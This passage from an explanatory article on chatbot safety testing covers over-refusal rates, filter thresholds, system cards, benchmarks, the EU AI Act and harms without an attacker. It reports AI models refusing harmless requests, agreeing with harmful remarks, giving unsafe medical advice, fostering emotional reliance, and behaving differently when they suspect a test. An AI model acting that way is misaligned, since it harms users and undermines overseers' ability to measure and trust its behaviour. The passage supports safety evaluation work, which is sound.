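| Ordinary tasks | 66.7 | 66.7 | 74.2 | 72.8 |

These published attacks were much like the training examples, and IBM's own testers had more success against the smaller model, especially with unfamiliar attacks. Performance in ordinary use fell only slightly on average, but the larger model's mathematics score dropped from 84.1 to 79.6.

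The order of training matters too. Shbita and colleagues ended with a round of training against planted instructions so that general training could not weaken the protection. A developer who later retrains a protected model for another purpose should therefore repeat the attack tests.

### When a chatbot refuses too much

Mathematics and coding tests rarely include questions that resemble harmful requests, so a model can keep its scores on them even if it starts refusing to help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. Developers therefore measure over-refusal separately, as the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

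A model's refusal rate for harmless requests depends on how closely those requests resemble harmful ones. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a refusal rate of 0.04% for harmless requests in the child-safety tests, compared with 0.67% for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. A chatbot that answered everything would score 0%, so the figure is informative only alongside the share of harmful requests that the same model answers.

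Opus 5.5 illustrates the trade-off. Anthropic reports that it rarely refused harmless requests but responded safely to harmful ones slightly less often than Opus 5, with the difference mainly in requests about illegal drugs. The contrast was sharper when the model carried out tasks on a computer as an agent. Without Anthropic's production filters, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious requests least often.

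Filters face the same trade-off. A filter typically gives each message a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company set Fable 5's filters conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose, hypothetically, that they trigger in 4% of sessions and 0.5% of sessions involve misuse. Even if the filters catch every case of misuse, seven out of eight interrupted sessions are harmless.

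A developer can sometimes define more precisely what to block instead of changing the threshold for blocking. For Opus 5, Anthropic began allowing users to search source code for security flaws, as defenders often need to do, but still blocked the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters on Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those on Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic states that the filters are as robust as before, but the number of blocks can't confirm this, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

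When filters block a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers it if it is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers it if it is about biology. An honest user may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so a count of refusals would understate how much the filters harm such users.

### What system cards report

Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 covers single harmful and harmless requests as well as longer conversations. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and about the same on child safety and mental health. The tests also cover elections and political even-handedness. A rate of harmful replies misses some faults. For example, Anthropic writes that Opus 5's replies in conversation tended to be longer and more detailed than was desirable.

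The tests change between cards. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new kinds of attack. This makes the test more relevant, but the new model's score can be compared with an older model's only if the developer also runs the older model on the new version.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, as testers before release, and the UK AI Security Institute joined them for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Their involvement doesn't mean that any of them repeated the conversation tests. The METR findings that Mowshowitz quotes are about how well Mythos 5.2 does research tasks, and METR examined an early version that was better at AI research than the released one.

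A reader who has only the card can't rerun the conversations or read the replies to check whether the judge was right. Mowshowitz noticed "slippage" on some harmlessness measures in the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and he suspects that in many of these cases the model's reply was right and the scoring rules were wrong. Nobody outside the company can check this without the replies.

Even the developer may not know how well its tests predict ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 4% of the requests it treats as real and to none it treats as tests. If it recognises half of the test requests, the measured rate will be 2%, half the true rate. Better attacks won't correct this unless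 they also look more like real messages.

### A shared benchmark and a legal duty

With a shared benchmark, an outside body chooses the requests and the judge. In December 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, which sends a chatbot thousands of messages in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and specialist advice. MLCommons keeps some of the messages secret so that developers can't train on them. The grades run from "poor" to "excellent" and mostly depend on how a system's share of unacceptable replies compares with that of reference models. A chatbot that fails as often as the reference models can therefore get a middling grade, however high its failure rate. The first version also used only single messages, so it would have missed the pharmacy chatbot's failure in the sixth turn.

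Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce it with fines.

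Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate, and the testers may be the developer's own staff. It also concerns large-scale risks from the model. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on someone else's model doesn't normally take on the duty to test, and the article probably doesn't cover a wrong dose on the pharmacy's website, so the pharmacy has to find that failure itself.

### Harm without an attacker

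*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a chatbot can do harm without an attacker.

In the instigator effect, also called the Tay effect, the system itself produces harmful content. Whether content is harmful can depend on who hears it. For example, a chatbot read out a news story saying that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is a problem only if the user is a child.

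In the yea-sayer effect, the system agrees with a harmful remark or responds to it badly. The researchers also name the effect after ELIZA, an early chatbot that turned the user's words into replies. When testers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo joined in with a complaint about women.

The impostor effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in a safety-critical situation, such as a medical question, a fire or a threat of self-harm. In a study that Dinan and colleagues cite, a volunteer told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin and going out that night, and asked how many drinks they could have. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the volunteer concluded that they could drink until then, which the study classed as potentially fatal.

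A judge needs progressively more information to recognise these failures. The judge can recognise most insults from the reply alone, but must also read the user's message to spot the yea-sayer effect. In the Siri case, a toxicity filter would pass the whole exchange because neither the question nor the reply contains anything offensive. To recognise the failure, the judge would have to know that alcohol is dangerous with this drug and that a user might misunderstand the alarm.

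Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and modelling can reduce the instigator effect, but that reducing the other two effects requires the system to recognise its situation. They cite a chatbot trained on filtered data that produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately to abuse.

Attack-based tests can give a good score to the wrong response. In one study of abusive users, avoiding the subject worked best at preventing further abuse, but Dinan and colleagues warn that such a reply may seem to condone what the user said. Raters usually judged BlenderBot's replies safe when it changed the subject, but doing so would be a serious failure if the user had just mentioned wanting to hurt themselves.

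A developer can decide what to test by considering what users need and how much a mistake would hurt them. The World Economic Forum has proposed four levels of risk for the information that medical chatbots give, from addresses and opening times at the lowest level to treatment plans at the highest. For the pharmacy, this would mean testing many ordinary questions about doses and drug combinations, with the misspellings and omissions that customers make, before putting much effort into disguised requests.

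### Long conversations with people in distress

A refusal usually counts as a pass in an attack test, but "I can't help with that" can be one of the worst possible replies to someone in a crisis. The tester therefore has to check whether the chatbot noticed the danger, responded with care and pointed the person towards help.

Warning signs may also be spread over many messages. A user might mention sleeping badly early on, losing a job an hour later and giving away a pet near the end. None of these would trigger a filter, and a test that uses single messages would show the chatbot only one of them. An agreeable chatbot is a particular risk because it may go along with the user's growing hopelessness.

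In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. This is the company's own figure, and a relative reduction doesn't show how many poor replies remain. If 30% of replies had fallen short before the update, 6% to 10.5% still would, compared with 0.2% to 0.35% if only 1% had.

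OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Dinan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021, giving the example of a companion chatbot that comforts lonely people but makes them less tolerant of other people's limited patience. Each reply might pass a harm test even though the overall pattern is harmful, so testers have to judge whole conversations, and perhaps several together.

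Anthropic notes that users who mention suicide often have ambiguous intentions and that the right response isn't always clear. Its tests include artificial single messages without context and conversations of several turns. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of the multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Opus 4.6. The summary links the improvement to updated graders that check, among other things, whether the chatbot refers the user to crisis services. If the 64% came from the older graders, some of the 30-point gain may reflect the change in graders rather than better responses.

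Progress has not been steady either. Anthropic found the worse replies in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only about two months after the Mythos Preview card. A developer has to repeat these tests for each new model, even if the previous one did well.

In artificial conversations, a model that plays a distressed user may express distress more clearly than a real person would, and a test that lasts an hour can't reproduce months of daily use. Reviewing real conversations avoids these problems but raises questions of privacy, and crises are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a risk of suicide, a reviewer who read 2,000 at random would find about two.

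Developers can use a classifier to pick out the conversations most likely to involve a crisis, so that people can review them. But the classifier may overlook the same signs as the chatbot, especially if both learned from similar data. The review could then leave out the people whose hints the chatbot missed, so reviewers also need to read some long conversations that the classifier did not flag.
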